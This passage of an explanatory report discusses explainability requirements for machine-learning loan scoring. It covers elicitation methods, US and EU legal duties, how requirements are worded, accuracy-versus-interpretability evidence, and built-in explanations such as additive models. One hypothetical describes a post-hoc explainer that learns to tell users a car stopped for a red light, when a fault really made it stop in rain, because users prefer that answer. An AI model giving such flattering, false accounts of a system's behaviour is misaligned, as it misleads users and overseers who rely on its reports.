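|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct needs per participant, before seeing the taxonomy | 3.2 | 10.7 | 1.7 |
| Distinct needs per participant, after seeing it as well | 4.5 | 14.8 | 1.9 |
| Distinct needs per person-hour, before seeing the taxonomy | 5.9 | 12.7 | 9.2 |

Interviews found the most needs for the time spent, even counting the interviewer's hours. The survey found the most overall, with 364 distinct needs compared with 133 from the nine interviews in the two-step version, but it also had more repetition. Only about 25 needs came up in both, so a team that relies on one method will probably miss many needs. The researchers recommend combining interviews with a survey.

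They also recommend showing the taxonomy late. Interviewees who saw it from the start named 11.7 distinct needs on average, compared with 14.8 for those who saw it later. But each group had only nine people, and the late group's interviews lasted longer. Seeing the taxonomy did lead people to subjects they hadn't thought of. The late group named no needs about security or privacy before seeing it, and three afterwards.

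The why-not mentality may have inflated these counts, because a method that encourages people to name more needs may also encourage them to name things they would never look at. Nobody checked which needs arose while the employees were working. The total also includes missing features, which are often requests for new functions. The bank should treat a long list from interviews as a set of candidates and find out which ones matter by watching people use a draft letter. Sipos and colleagues avoided much of this problem by giving the art historians a real task and not prompting them to ask for explanations.

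Observation normally requires a system to observe, which a team planning early may not have yet. Burgath, Vahlhaus and colleagues (2026), in *How Use Case Tables Enable the Elicitation of Explanation Needs*, tried use case tables instead. These tables describe step by step how a person and a system reach a goal, and engineers often write them before they build anything. Thirteen employees of one company read twelve tables and noted wherever they would want an explanation. In 40 to 50 minutes, without an interviewer, they identified 153 explanation needs, or about twelve per person.

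Six of the tables described Microsoft Teams, which the employees knew well, and six described a specialist program the company had recently introduced for designing electrical grids. The grid program accounted for 105 of the needs, although its tables had slightly fewer steps. The employees' unfamiliarity with the grid program may explain the difference, but so may its specialist purpose.

For the loan model, one step might read "The system retrieves the applicant's credit report". A reader could ask which agency the report comes from, how old it is and what happens if it's wrong. The bank would then learn, before writing any code, that it has to log the report. This partly answers the objection that a team without a prototype can only guess which explanations people need. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers wrote the tables from finished software and the participants may have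 pictured the real screens. Burgath and colleagues plan to try the method in a project under development and to check whether the same needs arise in use.

### What the law requires

Chazette and colleagues list laws and norms among the influences on explainability requirements, along with users' expectations, cultural and corporate values, the subject area and the project's constraints. For a lender, the law determines some of the variables before the team interviews anyone.

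In the United States, the rule is Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, the applicant is entitled to the specific principal reasons. The lender can't just state that she failed to meet its internal standards or reach a qualifying score. The official commentary adds that the reasons must relate to factors the scoring system scored, and that more than four are unlikely to help. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. A notice that lists "length of employment" might therefore satisfy the regulation but leave her unsure whether she had been in her job for too short a time.

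Article 15 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to access the data an organisation holds about them and to receive "meaningful information" about some automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice clarified the second right in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment had found her credit insufficient. The court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not meet this requirement. It suggested that it might be enough to tell her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then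 weighs the two sides' interests.

The ruling is closer than the American rule to the definition by Chazette and colleagues, because under the ruling an explanation that the person can't follow doesn't count. "Actually applied" refers to the procedure that produced this refusal, so the bank also has to record which version of the model it was using that day.

The EU's AI Act adds two duties for high-risk systems, which include most systems for assessing people's creditworthiness. Under Article 13, the provider must design the system so that the organisation deploying it can interpret its output and use it appropriately, and must supply instructions. This information is for the bank and its staff, though a bank that builds its own model may be both provider and deployer. Under Article 86, an applicant who considers that a significant decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights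 can obtain a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right also applies when a loan officer makes the final decision, but only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them for high-risk systems (The National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). For uses such as credit scoring, they now apply from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from Article 13, so a bank shouldn't assume without legal advice that the postponement covers it.

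A team should note beside each requirement whether it comes from a law or an interview, because legal requirements aren't negotiable. If a loan officer's wish for a colour chart conflicts with another goal, the team can compromise on it, but it must still give applicants the reasons for a refusal.

### Turning a wish into a requirement

Interviews, questions and legal advice may still produce a requirement like "The decision should be transparent", which is too vague for a developer to build from or a tester to check. Kücherer, Gerasch and colleagues (2025), in *Elicitation and Documentation of Explainability Requirements in a Medical Information Systems Context*, reviewed 16 studies and found much more attention to eliciting explainability requirements than to documenting them. In response, they developed a template and tried it on a system that recognises the phases of a surgical operation.

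A group at Leibniz University Hannover approached the problem by asking what a well-written explainability requirement looks like. The guideline in *From Quality Properties to Practice*, published in June 2026, has ten properties:

- **Unambiguity:** the requirement allows only one interpretation.
- **Clarity:** its intent is obvious at once.
- **Understandability:** everyone who has to use it can follow it.
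- **Verifiability:** an objective test can show whether the system meets it.
- **Readability:** the sentences are short and simple.
- **Structuredness:** it follows a fixed pattern or template.
- **Singularity:** it covers exactly one thing.
- **Objectivity:** it contains facts that people can check, and no value judgements.
- **Terminological clarity:** it defines its terms.
- **Completeness:** it names the actor, the trigger, what the system does and the expected outcome.

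The researchers collected 24 candidate properties from the literature, checked them in interviews with three developers and reduced them to 21. Twenty practitioners then rated these for usefulness. Clarity, understandability and readability overlap a good deal, since the advice for all three is essentially to use plain words and short sentences. Verifiability and completeness are the hard properties for explanations.

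The bank can rewrite its sentence in four steps. The figures are illustrative.

1. **Fill in the variables.** "An applicant whom the bank has refused must be able to understand from the refusal letter why it refused her." The sentence now has an addressee, an aspect and a context, but two testers could still disagree about whether she understands.
2. **Split it.** The sentence covers both what the letter contains, which is a function, and what it achieves, which is a quality, so each needs its own requirement.
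3. **Define the terms.** "Why" becomes "the main reasons". The bank might define these as the inputs that would lower the applicant's estimate most if she had the typical values of approved applicants.
4. **Add a test.** The team decides who will read the letters, what they will have to do and how many must succeed.

The result is a pair of requirements:

- "When the bank refuses a personal loan, the refusal letter must state the main reasons, up to a maximum of four, using only terms from the customer glossary."
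- "After reading a sample refusal letter without help, at least 40 out of 50 test readers who have never worked in lending must correctly pick its main reasons from a list of eight."

A tester can check the first requirement by comparing letters with the bank's records. Testing the second requires volunteers, and the bank will have to defend its choice of 40 out of 50 because neither the definition nor the guideline gives a threshold. Neither requirement guarantees that the stated reasons are the ones the model used, so the bank also needs a requirement on faithfulness and a different kind of test for it.

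The developer's version is shorter: "For any refusal in the past two years, a developer must be able to retrieve the input values, the credit report and the model version within ten minutes." It covers only her access to the material she needs to investigate, not her understanding, so the bank would pair it with a measure such as the planted fault.

The Hannover group deliberately left correctness out of the guideline, although practitioners had ranked it among the most important properties. A requirement is correct if it matches what people need, which nobody can judge from the wording alone. The two requirements for the letter could satisfy all ten properties and still be wrong if applicants care mainly about how to appeal.

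The group then built the guideline into a tool in which a language model, GPT-4o-mini, drafts a requirement, scores it on each property and suggests corrections. Six practitioners who work with requirements each wrote three by hand and three with the tool, all based on app reviews. The average time was 1 minute 51 seconds by hand and 1 minute 25 seconds with the tool, a reduction of 23.5 per cent. In a second study, 18 software developers rated how well written the requirements were and how much they would help with implementation. Neither rating differed significantly between the handwritten requirements and those written with the tool.

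This is weak evidence for the tool and no evidence for the guideline. Participants used the guideline in both conditions, so the time saved can only come from the tool or from practice. Practice may well explain it, because everyone wrote by hand first. With six people, the saving is also very uncertain, and the researchers' statistical model is compatible with a large reduction or almost none. The 18 developers' ratings don't establish that the two sets of requirements were equally good, since a study this small could miss a moderate difference. Nobody has yet compared requirements written with the guideline to requirements written without it.

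In one of the worst-rated results, the tool wrote a requirement for a mathematics app to provide explanations that make its interface easier to understand, and suggested tooltips and clearer error messages. The requirement didn't specify which parts of the interface were confusing or how anyone would know that the explanations had worked. Another of the worst-rated requirements asked for error-free juice quantities in a shopping list, which is a request to fix a bug.

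The tool allows for cases where an explanation is the wrong remedy. It sorts requirements into direct replies to a user, explanations inside the software, and changes to the system that make an explanation unnecessary. If many applicants ask what "debt-to-income ratio" means, the bank can define the term on its form or replace it with "the share of your monthly income that goes on debt payments".

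## Settling conflicts between explanation and other goals

A bank that has collected requirements from everyone involved probably can't meet them all. Applicants want exact reasons, the fraud team wants to keep the rules secret, and the risk department wants the most accurate model, even if no one can interpret it. In Gomes and colleagues' process, the team deals with such conflicts in the second stage, negotiation.

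*Explanation Engineering* suggests two ways to settle a conflict. The team can rank its audiences and its aims for the model, work out which goals matter most to each audience, and drop the lower-ranked goal when two conflict. Or it can look for a compromise, which the paper considers more useful where one exists. Ranking is quick, but ranking whole audiences is crude, because if regulators rank above applicants, a regulator's minor wish will override an applicant's urgent need. It is safer to set aside the goals that the law has already fixed and rank the rest individually.

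The team also removes unrealistic goals. The developers may not have time for every goal, even if each is feasible on its own, or the model may not be able to support one. For example, the team could remove "explain why a short time in a job causes default", because the model has learned only a correlation. Gomes and colleagues' example is less convincing. They think a decision tree of moderate depth is too simple to provide explanations at several levels of complexity, but a bank could show an applicant the three questions that led to her refusal and give the regulator the whole tree.

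### What explanations help and harm

To help teams notice conflicts so they can negotiate over them, Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2021), in *Exploring Explainability*, catalogued 57 qualities that explainability can affect. They found 104 papers by hand, then added another 125 by following citations in both directions. They labelled passages that described an effect on some quality and noted whether the effect was good or bad. Seven requirements engineers then checked the results. Before a workshop, they received the list of qualities without the good or bad labels and judged how explainability might affect each one in several imagined systems. At the workshop, the engineers compared their answers with the literature.

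Explainability has only positive effects on 36 of the qualities, only negative effects on 7, and both on 14. Development cost, trade secrets and the ability to respond in real time are among the seven. The mixed cases are more interesting:

- **Usability:** explanations can make a system easier to use, or overwhelm people with information.
- **User efficiency:** a loan officer needs time to read an explanation, but it may help him reach a judgement sooner.
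- **User effectiveness:** he may decide more accurately, or the explanation may persuade him to accept a wrong estimate.

A plus or minus means that a paper or an expert described a positive or negative effect. It doesn't show how large the effect is or when it occurs, so the catalogue works as a checklist but can't settle a conflict by itself. The 36 positive entries also don't show that explanations are usually worth having, because one serious harm can outweigh many small benefits.

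Engineers can apply such a checklist to a particular system by drawing a softgoal interdependency graph, one of several notations that Chazette and colleagues mention. A softgoal is a goal with no sharp line between success and failure, such as "refused applicants understand why". The graph has a node for each softgoal and each design option, with arrows from the options to the softgoals they affect. A label on each arrow shows the effect: "++" if the option is enough to achieve the goal, "+" if it helps, "−" if it hurts and "−−" if it makes the goal unattainable.

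The table below shows a small graph for the bank's refusal letter, with one arrow for each filled cell. The judgements are illustrative.

| Design option | Applicants understand | Letter is quick to read | Scoring method stays secret | Model is hard to game | Running costs stay low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name up to four main reasons | + | + | | | |
| Add the exact limits | + | − | − | − | |
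| Print the full formula | − | −− | −− | −− | |
| Offer a call with a loan officer | + | | | | − |

The bank can drop the full formula, since it hurts four goals and helps none. The exact limits are harder to judge, and counting the signs won't help because the signs don't measure how much each effect matters. People still have to decide, but the graph records what they weighed.

### The accuracy dispute

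According to Gomes and colleagues, the most common trade-off that designers of machine-learning systems face is between transparency and performance. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), an influential survey, describes interpretability as declining when better performance requires more complexity, but cautions that complex models aren't necessarily more accurate.

A sound argument supports the common view. Developers make a model interpretable by restricting its form, for instance to a few rules or a sum of separate effects. The best model within a restricted class can't fit the training data better than the best model overall. If defaults depend on a combination of circumstances that the restricted form can't express, the model will miss it. But the bank needs to predict defaults among new applicants, and a flexible model can also fit accidents in the old data. In that case,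 the restriction may improve predictions.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, is the best-known critic of the common view that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) calls this view a myth. Her claim is mainly about structured data, such as tables, whose features have a natural meaning. On such data, she argues, neural networks and boosted trees (large collections of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones) often do no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules. She also criticises a chart from the US defence research agency that shows accuracy falling as explainability rises. The chart was not based on data, and its axes had no units.

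Rudin adds that an interpretable model can lead to better accuracy because people who understand it notice mistakes in the data. In a project she worked on to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset, but interpreting the results and reprocessing the data brought significant improvements. This account of how data scientists work is plausible, but she gives no figure for the improvement.

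### Many models, nearly the same accuracy

Why should a simple model ever match a complex one? Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, answer with the idea of a Rashomon set. The statistician Leo Breiman had borrowed the name from a Japanese film that gives four different views of the same murder. The set contains every model that is nearly as good as the best one:

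R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

Here F is the class of models under consideration, L(f) is the error of model f, f* is the model with the lowest error, and ε is the extra error one is willing to tolerate.

Rudin and colleagues' main example uses loan data that the credit-scoring company FICO released for a competition on explaining black-box models. They tried seven kinds of model on the records, which have 23 features. An interpretable additive model predicted 73.8 per cent of cases correctly and logistic regression 73.1 per cent, compared with 72.3 per cent for boosted trees and 72.2 per cent for an eight-layer neural network. With a tolerance of two percentage points, every model except the random forest, at 69.7 per cent, belongs to the Rashomon set. The results varied by about two points between test samples, so the exact order means little. A decision tree with seven end points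 also reached about 72 per cent.

The theoretical argument rests on the assumption that every complex model has a simple model within some small distance of it, meaning that the two make similar predictions. If the Rashomon set is large enough to hold several separate balls of that radius, each ball contains a simple model, which is also accurate because it lies inside the set. Rudin and colleagues think that random noise in outcomes is one cause of large Rashomon sets. Lending is a natural candidate because whether a borrower defaults depends partly on illnesses and job losses that no application form could reveal.

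Both premises can fail. Simple models may perform much worse than complex ones, or there may be few good models of any kind. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) acknowledges that the Rashomon Effect may be weaker in problems without noise. The FICO data also come from borrowers whose outcomes are especially hard to predict. One of the 23 features is an external risk estimate, so some of the complexity may already be contained in a score that the simple model uses as an input.

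The Rashomon set makes negotiation easier because the bank can choose among equally accurate models by other criteria, such as requiring that higher debts never lower the estimated risk. Rudin and colleagues describe algorithms that find all the good models of certain simple types, often within minutes, so people can browse them instead of retraining a model after each objection.

When Rudin and colleagues scrambled the external risk estimate, the error of the boosted trees rose by 18 per cent and that of the additive model by 1 per cent. The same applicant could therefore receive different reasons for a refusal from two equally accurate models, and each explanation could be true of its model.

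### What recent comparisons found

One loan dataset isn't enough to settle a general dispute. In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, Krishnamoorthy (2026) compared six methods on 24 real datasets from areas such as credit risk, marketing and health. The comparison used AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive case (for loans, a defaulter) than to a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

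| Method | Type | Mean AUC | Mean number of components |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 0.9094 | 3,051 |
| Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) | Interpretable, additive | 0.9080 | 2,278 |
| XGBoost | Boosted trees | 0.9079 | 1,674 |
| RuleFit | Interpretable, rules | 0.9003 | 133 |
| IAIML-R | Interpretable, patterns | 0.9002 | 140 |
| IAIML-A | Interpretable, patterns | 0.8980 | 134 |

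The EBM, which adds up a separate effect for each feature and some pairs of features, practically ties with the boosted trees. The compact methods trail LightGBM by about 0.01, so they put roughly one more pair of cases in every hundred in the wrong order. The small trade-off here is between accuracy and compactness.

How much this matters depends on what "interpretable" means. An EBM with 2,278 table entries is easy to read one curve at a time, but nobody could hold all of it in mind. Krishnamoorthy's component counts are only a rough guide, since a table entry, a rule and the end point of a tree aren't equally hard to read. IAIML is also his own method, so the comparison is most useful for the other four, where he had less reason to favor a result.

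Other results mostly agree. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025) reproduces figures from the documentation of the software package that includes the EBM. The EBM scored 0.928 against XGBoost's 0.927 at predicting incomes, both scored 0.981 at detecting card fraud, and the EBM led by 0.898 to 0.851 on heart disease. The package's developers have an interest in the outcome, but Krishnamoorthy's comparison supports the near-tie. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (Laub, Pho and Wong, 2025) reports that the additive neural network it proposes beat the alternatives in most of its tests.

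Additive models lose some accuracy when they leave out combinations of features. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) introduces a model that lets a feature's effect depend on other features. It closed a median of 31 per cent of the gap between additive models and XGBoost in classification and 37 per cent in regression, so most of the gap remained. Keeping a model compact can also lengthen training. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to keep models sparse took significantly longer to train.

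Most of these comparisons use boosted trees as the black box to beat, a baseline that is now out of date. Tabular foundation models are large neural networks pretrained to make predictions from tables. Given a bank's past cases as input, they can usually predict new ones without further training. The TabArena benchmark ranks methods on 51 datasets by Elo, the rating system used in chess. In *TabArena* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, a tuned version of the boosted-tree method LightGBM was 37 points behind the leading single model. In *Thinking in Depth* (2026), LightGBM was 400 points behind the foundation model TabFM. According to *Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026), a gap of that size means the stronger method should win about 91 per cent of the time. By November 2026 another foundation model, Kumo-Tabular, led the 99 methods in *TabAbax* (2026).

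Elo ratings count wins and ignore margins, so a model could earn a high rating by winning nearly every time by a trivial amount. Even so, a method that ties with LightGBM probably no longer matches the best black box. Rudin's claim may still hold for noisy loan data, where no model can do very well, but someone needs to test it against the new models.

### Which side is right for which data

Rudin's position is strongest for tabular data with meaningful features and noisy outcomes, which is common in lending, criminal justice and medicine. Small datasets also favour simpler models, because flexible models are more likely to fit chance patterns.

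The common view that interpretability reduces accuracy is right about raw images, sound and text. A single pixel has no useful meaning, so a short rule about pixels would be neither accurate nor informative. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, but she argues that developers can build some interpretability into those models too. The common view is also right about tables in which the outcome depends on many features acting together. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy on such data in exchange for being interpretable.

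The bank can't tell from the literature which case it is in, but it can train both kinds of model and measure the difference. Suppose the black box would prevent 15 more defaults per 10,000 loans, at an average loss of 4,000 euros. It would then save 60,000 euros per 10,000 loans, which the bank can compare with the cost of explaining the model. For high-stakes decisions, Rudin considers black boxes useful for steps such as measuring baseline performance, but not generally as the final goal. The bank should decide before it sees the results how large a difference would justify a black box, or the risk department will be tempted to call any difference important.

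It may also be possible to choose features that balance predictive power with ease of understanding. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Explanations*, asked people to rate how well they understood the features in two datasets, one on telephone customers and one on smokers. They picked the ten most predictive features in each and kept the five that people understood best. Models using these features still classified well. The researchers judged the resulting explanations more understandable at face value, but had not yet tested them on users.

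### Speed, secrecy, privacy and gaming

**Response time.** Producing an explanation can take longer than making the prediction. Gomes and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, whose driver needs an explanation quickly enough to take over if the car makes a mistake. A full analysis afterwards would come too late, so they suggest building in a component that produces explanations while the system runs. The bank, by contrast, can return a decision in seconds, save the inputs and the model version, and prepare the letter overnight. But a loan officer with the customer at his desk can't wait that long, so the team should set a separate time limit for each addressee.

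**Trade secrets.** COMPAS is a commercial tool that US courts have used in bail and parole decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, and the company keeps the method secret. The news organisation ProPublica built a simpler model to imitate it and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin argues that this didn't follow, because age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model that uses race can imitate one that doesn't. She thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS doesn't use race. Because the method was secret, outsiders had to guess how it worked, and the company couldn't refute them without disclosing it.

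Rudin also reports that three rules based on age and past crimes predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. A company can't easily charge for three rules that anyone can copy, so secrecy may protect the company's income more than the model's accuracy. A bank is in a different position because it earns money from loans, not from selling predictions. If it buys its scores from a supplier, it should negotiate access to the reasons behind them before signing the contract.

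Explanations that show similar past cases can expose private information about the people in the training data. Gomes and colleagues suggest explaining a fraud alert by presenting other examples of fraud, which would be other customers' transactions. If a bank showed a refused loan applicant a similar borrower who had defaulted, it would reveal that person's finances, and in a small town removing the name might not be enough. The bank could instead use an invented profile or an average over many borrowers, which protects past customers but gives up the method's main attraction, that the example is real. Explanations can also help protect privacy. Chazette and colleagues note that they can reveal which features are correlated with sensitive information, so that developers can remove those features.

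Disclosing a decision rule can help applicants game it. Suppose the bank announces that it refuses anyone whose debt payments exceed 35 per cent of income. An applicant at 40 per cent could borrow from a relative to pay off her credit card the day before applying, then run the debt up again a week later. This would improve her ratio without reducing her risk. If she paid off the debt for good, the disclosure would have helped both her and the bank.

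The danger therefore depends on whether people can change a feature without changing what it stands for. Applicants can easily adjust their balance on a single day, but they would find it hard to fake a long repayment record. The bank could replace the daily balance with a twelve-month average and then disclose the reason more safely. This is often a better compromise than secrecy, since applicants can discover a badly chosen rule by trial and error anyway.

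### How much explanation is enough

The last task in the negotiation stage is to decide how much to explain to each audience. Gomes and colleagues recommend finding the least explanation that satisfies an audience and providing it with as few resources as possible. In their example, a system could explain a predicted house price by showing a very similar house from the training data and adjusting its price for differences, such as an extra room. Or it could derive an equation that approximates the price from all the inputs. If both would satisfy the buyer, they would choose the comparison, because the equation takes more effort and may not be feasible for a complex model.

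The bank can judge the refusal letter by its existing requirement that at least 40 out of 50 test readers pick out the main reasons. If a letter with four reasons passes, the exact limits are unnecessary and would only make it longer and easier to exploit. If it fails, the team has a reason to reopen the question.

This approach works well when the people who need the explanation take part in the negotiation, but applicants usually don't. The bank pays for the explanations, benefits from keeping them short and decides what counts as satisfactory. It should therefore give someone the job of arguing for applicants, perhaps a member of the complaints team, who knows what people ask after a refusal.

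## Choices before and during training that decide what can be explained

Once the bank has settled what to explain to whom, it needs material for the explanations. Gomes and colleagues gather it in their third stage, knowledge extraction, which runs alongside the building of the model. They divide a machine-learning system into data, features, models and "data pipes", the steps that combine and transform the models' outputs. The team asks a few questions about each part:

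- **Data:** Where did the data come from, and what does each entry mean?
- **Features:** How did the developers make the features, and what do these add to the raw data?
- **Models:** Which inputs does the model receive, which of them matter most for a given prediction, and what type of model is it?
- **Data pipes:** How does the system combine the outputs of several models and turn them into a decision?

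Some components need no explanation. A routine that opens files has no bearing on a refusal, and one that averages a balance over a day is self-explanatory. The team can answer many of the remaining questions at any time if it has kept the right records. Other answers depend on choices it must make before or during training.

### Data: sources, training set and checkpoints

The easiest of these choices is to record where the training data came from. In a page or two, the staff can state which years the loans cover, which applicants they left out and why, and what counts as a default. They can also note that the bank knows the outcomes only of loans it granted, so the model has learned nothing directly about applicants the bank turned away. A developer who joins later could work out this last point herself, but she couldn't tell from the file that, say, a column called "status" changed its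 meaning when the bank replaced its software.

If a bank keeps its training data, it can trace a prediction back to the past loans that shaped it. The most direct way is to remove one loan, retrain the model and see how much the applicant's estimate changes. If the estimate falls from 14 to 13.8 per cent, that loan had raised it by 0.2 percentage points. The bank can do this years later if it also keeps the code and the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices in training. A small loan model trains in minutes, so the bank can realistically check a few hundred suspicious records this way.

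Larger models need a shortcut. One family of methods uses checkpoints, copies of the model that developers save at intervals during training. It estimates how much training on a past case z helped the model fit a new case z′:

influence(z, z′) ≈ Σₜ ηₜ ∇L(wₜ, z) · ∇L(wₜ, z′)

Here wₜ is the model's weights at checkpoint t, ηₜ is the size of the training steps at that point, and ∇L is the direction in which the error on a case rises fastest. If the directions for the past case and the new case agree, a training step on the past case also improved the fit to the new one, and if they oppose each other, it made that fit worse. Developers who saved only the final model can apply the formula to that one snapshot or repeat the training run to recreate the other checkpoints. The formula also needs the past case itself, so the checkpoints can't be used this way without the training data.

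For very large models, even estimating influence may take too much computation. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a language model that the company Guide Labs trained on 320 graphics processors for about 21 days. They considered the classical influence calculation intractable at that scale, so they instead look up the training passages most similar to the model's output. While labelling the data, they had already computed a list of 1,024 numbers for each of some 11 billion passages, so they could build the search index without processing the text again. The compressed index takes up about 808 gigabytes. In searches for passages known to be in the index, the right one was among the first ten results 96.8 per cent of the time.

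The researchers stress that this measures similarity, not causation. A passage can resemble an output without having influenced it, just as a past borrower can resemble an applicant without having affected the estimate for her.

The conflict with data protection matters here too, because the bank can't trace predictions back to old applications that it has had to delete.

### Features: keeping them readable

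Developers often compress many related inputs into a few features. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the weighted mixture of inputs that varies most from one applicant to the next, then the mixture that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. With each input measured in standard deviations from the average, one component might be:

C = 0.6 × income − 0.7 × debt + 0.4 × time in job

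If a low value of component C counts against an applicant in the model, an accurate feature attribution would show that component C was too low, and she would learn nothing from it.

Sometimes the bank can still work out how each original input affects the risk score. In a linear model, it can multiply the model's coefficient for C by each input's weight in C. If the model adds −0.5 × C to the score and debt has a weight of −0.7, each standard deviation of extra debt adds −0.5 × −0.7 = 0.35. In a more complex model the effects are harder to separate, but a post-model technique can treat the PCA step and the model as one system and vary the original inputs. Both methods require the original inputs and their weights in C.

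Liyanage and Thayasivam used card-fraud data whose publishers, to protect confidentiality, released most of the features only as principal components. An additive model such as the EBM can show exactly how each feature affects the predicted risk of fraud, but outsiders don't know what most of the features are.

Embeddings are harder to undo. An embedding is a list of numbers, often hundreds of them, that a neural network learns to use in place of a word, an image or a record. A bank might embed job titles so that similar jobs get similar numbers. The individual numbers have no names, and they aren't a simple mixture that can be multiplied out. Developers can still swap one job title for another and see how the estimate changes, but it is hard to tell which aspects of the job mattered. If the bank buys ready-made embeddings without the text behind them, it can't make the swap.

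Features with ordinary names also seem to be hard to understand when people can't tell what their values mean. Rossberg and colleagues measured how hard features are to understand with a questionnaire of eight or nine items per feature, covering its meaning, its measurement and its relation to the outcome. They converted the answers into a score they call "cost", from 1 (easiest) to 5 (hardest). In the data on smokers, the hardest feature was hearing in the left ear, which scored 3.38, probably because respondents didn't know the scale. In the data on telephone customers, it was "partner", which scored 2.88.

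When the researchers favoured understandable features, the accuracy of their four models changed by between −1.5 and +0.2 percentage points. The average cost of the chosen features fell by only 0.3 to 0.36 points. The ratings came from 54 people the researchers recruited through their own networks, not from the audience for the explanations.

Two explanations in the study show how data preparation can make an explanation unclear or wrong. One describes a customer's contract as not month-to-month, because the developers had split the contract type into several yes-or-no features, a common step called one-hot encoding. Naming the contract would have been clearer. Another gives a customer's tenure as 6,487.79. The dataset records tenure in months, so that would be about 540 years. The likely cause is a mistake in converting rescaled values back to their original units. A bank can avoid both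 problems by storing, with each feature, how it was made and how to word it in an explanation.

PCA has a different role in the preprint by Gomes and colleagues, who sort explanation techniques into "pre-ML" and "post-ML", with model building as the dividing line. Their "pre-ML" class includes PCA and clustering, which describe the data, and components that produce explanations as part of the system. These two groups need to be separated because they have different deadlines.

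Developers can run PCA or a cluster analysis long after training if the data still exist. These methods might show that applicants fall into three groups, or that income and debt tend to rise together. They use only the data, so they can't show which features the model relies on, although the preprint suggests using dimensionality reduction for that purpose. An input can vary widely between applicants and have no effect on the estimate. Built-in explanation, by contrast, is part of the computation that produces the prediction, so developers normally have to provide for it before or during training.

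### Model: computing a loan score from its parts

The preprint also argues, with good reason, for building explanations in, because an explanation that comes from the system's own computation is less likely to become inaccurate than one from a separate program. Suppose a separate program explains a self-driving car's actions and learns from users' reactions. If a fault makes the car stop whenever it rains, the program may learn to say that the car stopped for a red light, because users are happier to hear that.

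A generalized additive model (GAM) provides such an explanation by keeping the effects of its features apart:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

In the loan example, y is 1 if the borrower defaults and 0 if not, so E[y] is the probability of default, p. The constant β₀ is a starting value. Each fᵢ is a curve that assigns a contribution to every value of feature i, and the optional terms fᵢⱼ do the same for pairs of features. The link function g converts the probability to an unbounded scale on which contributions can be added. For a yes-or-no outcome, g is usually the logit, ln(p / (1 − p)).

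The EBM learns these curves one feature at a time. It uses a single feature to fit a shallow decision tree to the remaining errors, adds the result to that feature's curve, and moves on to the next feature, cycling through all the features many times. To make a prediction, the finished model looks up one number per term and adds them.

For the applicant with an estimate of 14 per cent, the lookup might give these illustrative figures:

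| Term | Her value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | – | −2.90 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 41 per cent | +0.72 |
| Time in current job | 5 months | +0.41 |
| Monthly income | 2,600 euros | +0.10 |
| Repayment history | No missed payments | −0.25 |
| Debt ratio and time in job together | 41 per cent, 5 months | +0.10 |
| **Total** | | **−1.82** |

Reversing the logit gives p = 1 / (1 + e^1.82) = 0.139, or about 14 per cent. The bank's limit of 10 per cent corresponds to a total of −2.20, so her total of −1.82 is 0.38 over the limit. If the job term and the joint term are both zero after three years in a job, then with that much time in hers, her total would be −2.33 and her estimate 8.9 per cent, so the bank would have approved the loan.

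These figures describe the model exactly, but they don't show what causes defaults. The bank can also identify the main reasons for its letter by comparing each of her contributions with a typical approved applicant's. It still has to decide how to report the joint term, which belongs to two features.

Developers can read such a model before they deploy it and notice things they don't want. In Liyanage and Thayasivam's model for predicting incomes, sex was the fourth most important feature. When they searched for settings that also narrowed the gap between predictions for men and women, sex fell to tenth place with almost no loss of accuracy. This doesn't prove that the new model treats women equally, since other features can stand in for sex.

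A transparent model can still be too long to read. Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, trained a model that raises each feature to a learned power and multiplies the results. For loan defaults it produced a formula with 42 features, which they cut down to a rule with seven. (Several of these describe payments on the loan itself, so the rule could help a bank monitor existing loans but not approve new ones.)

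A formula that raises each feature to a power can be converted into a scorecard. In one example, the powers are 1.4 for the use of available credit, −0.9 for months employed and −0.4 for age. Ignoring signs, the largest power gets 5 points and the others get points in proportion: 5 × 0.9 / 1.4 ≈ 3 and 5 × 0.4 / 1.4 ≈ 1. An applicant who uses a lot of her credit, hasn't been employed for long and isn't young scores 5 + 3 = 8. The limit is 6, so the scorecard flags her as risky.

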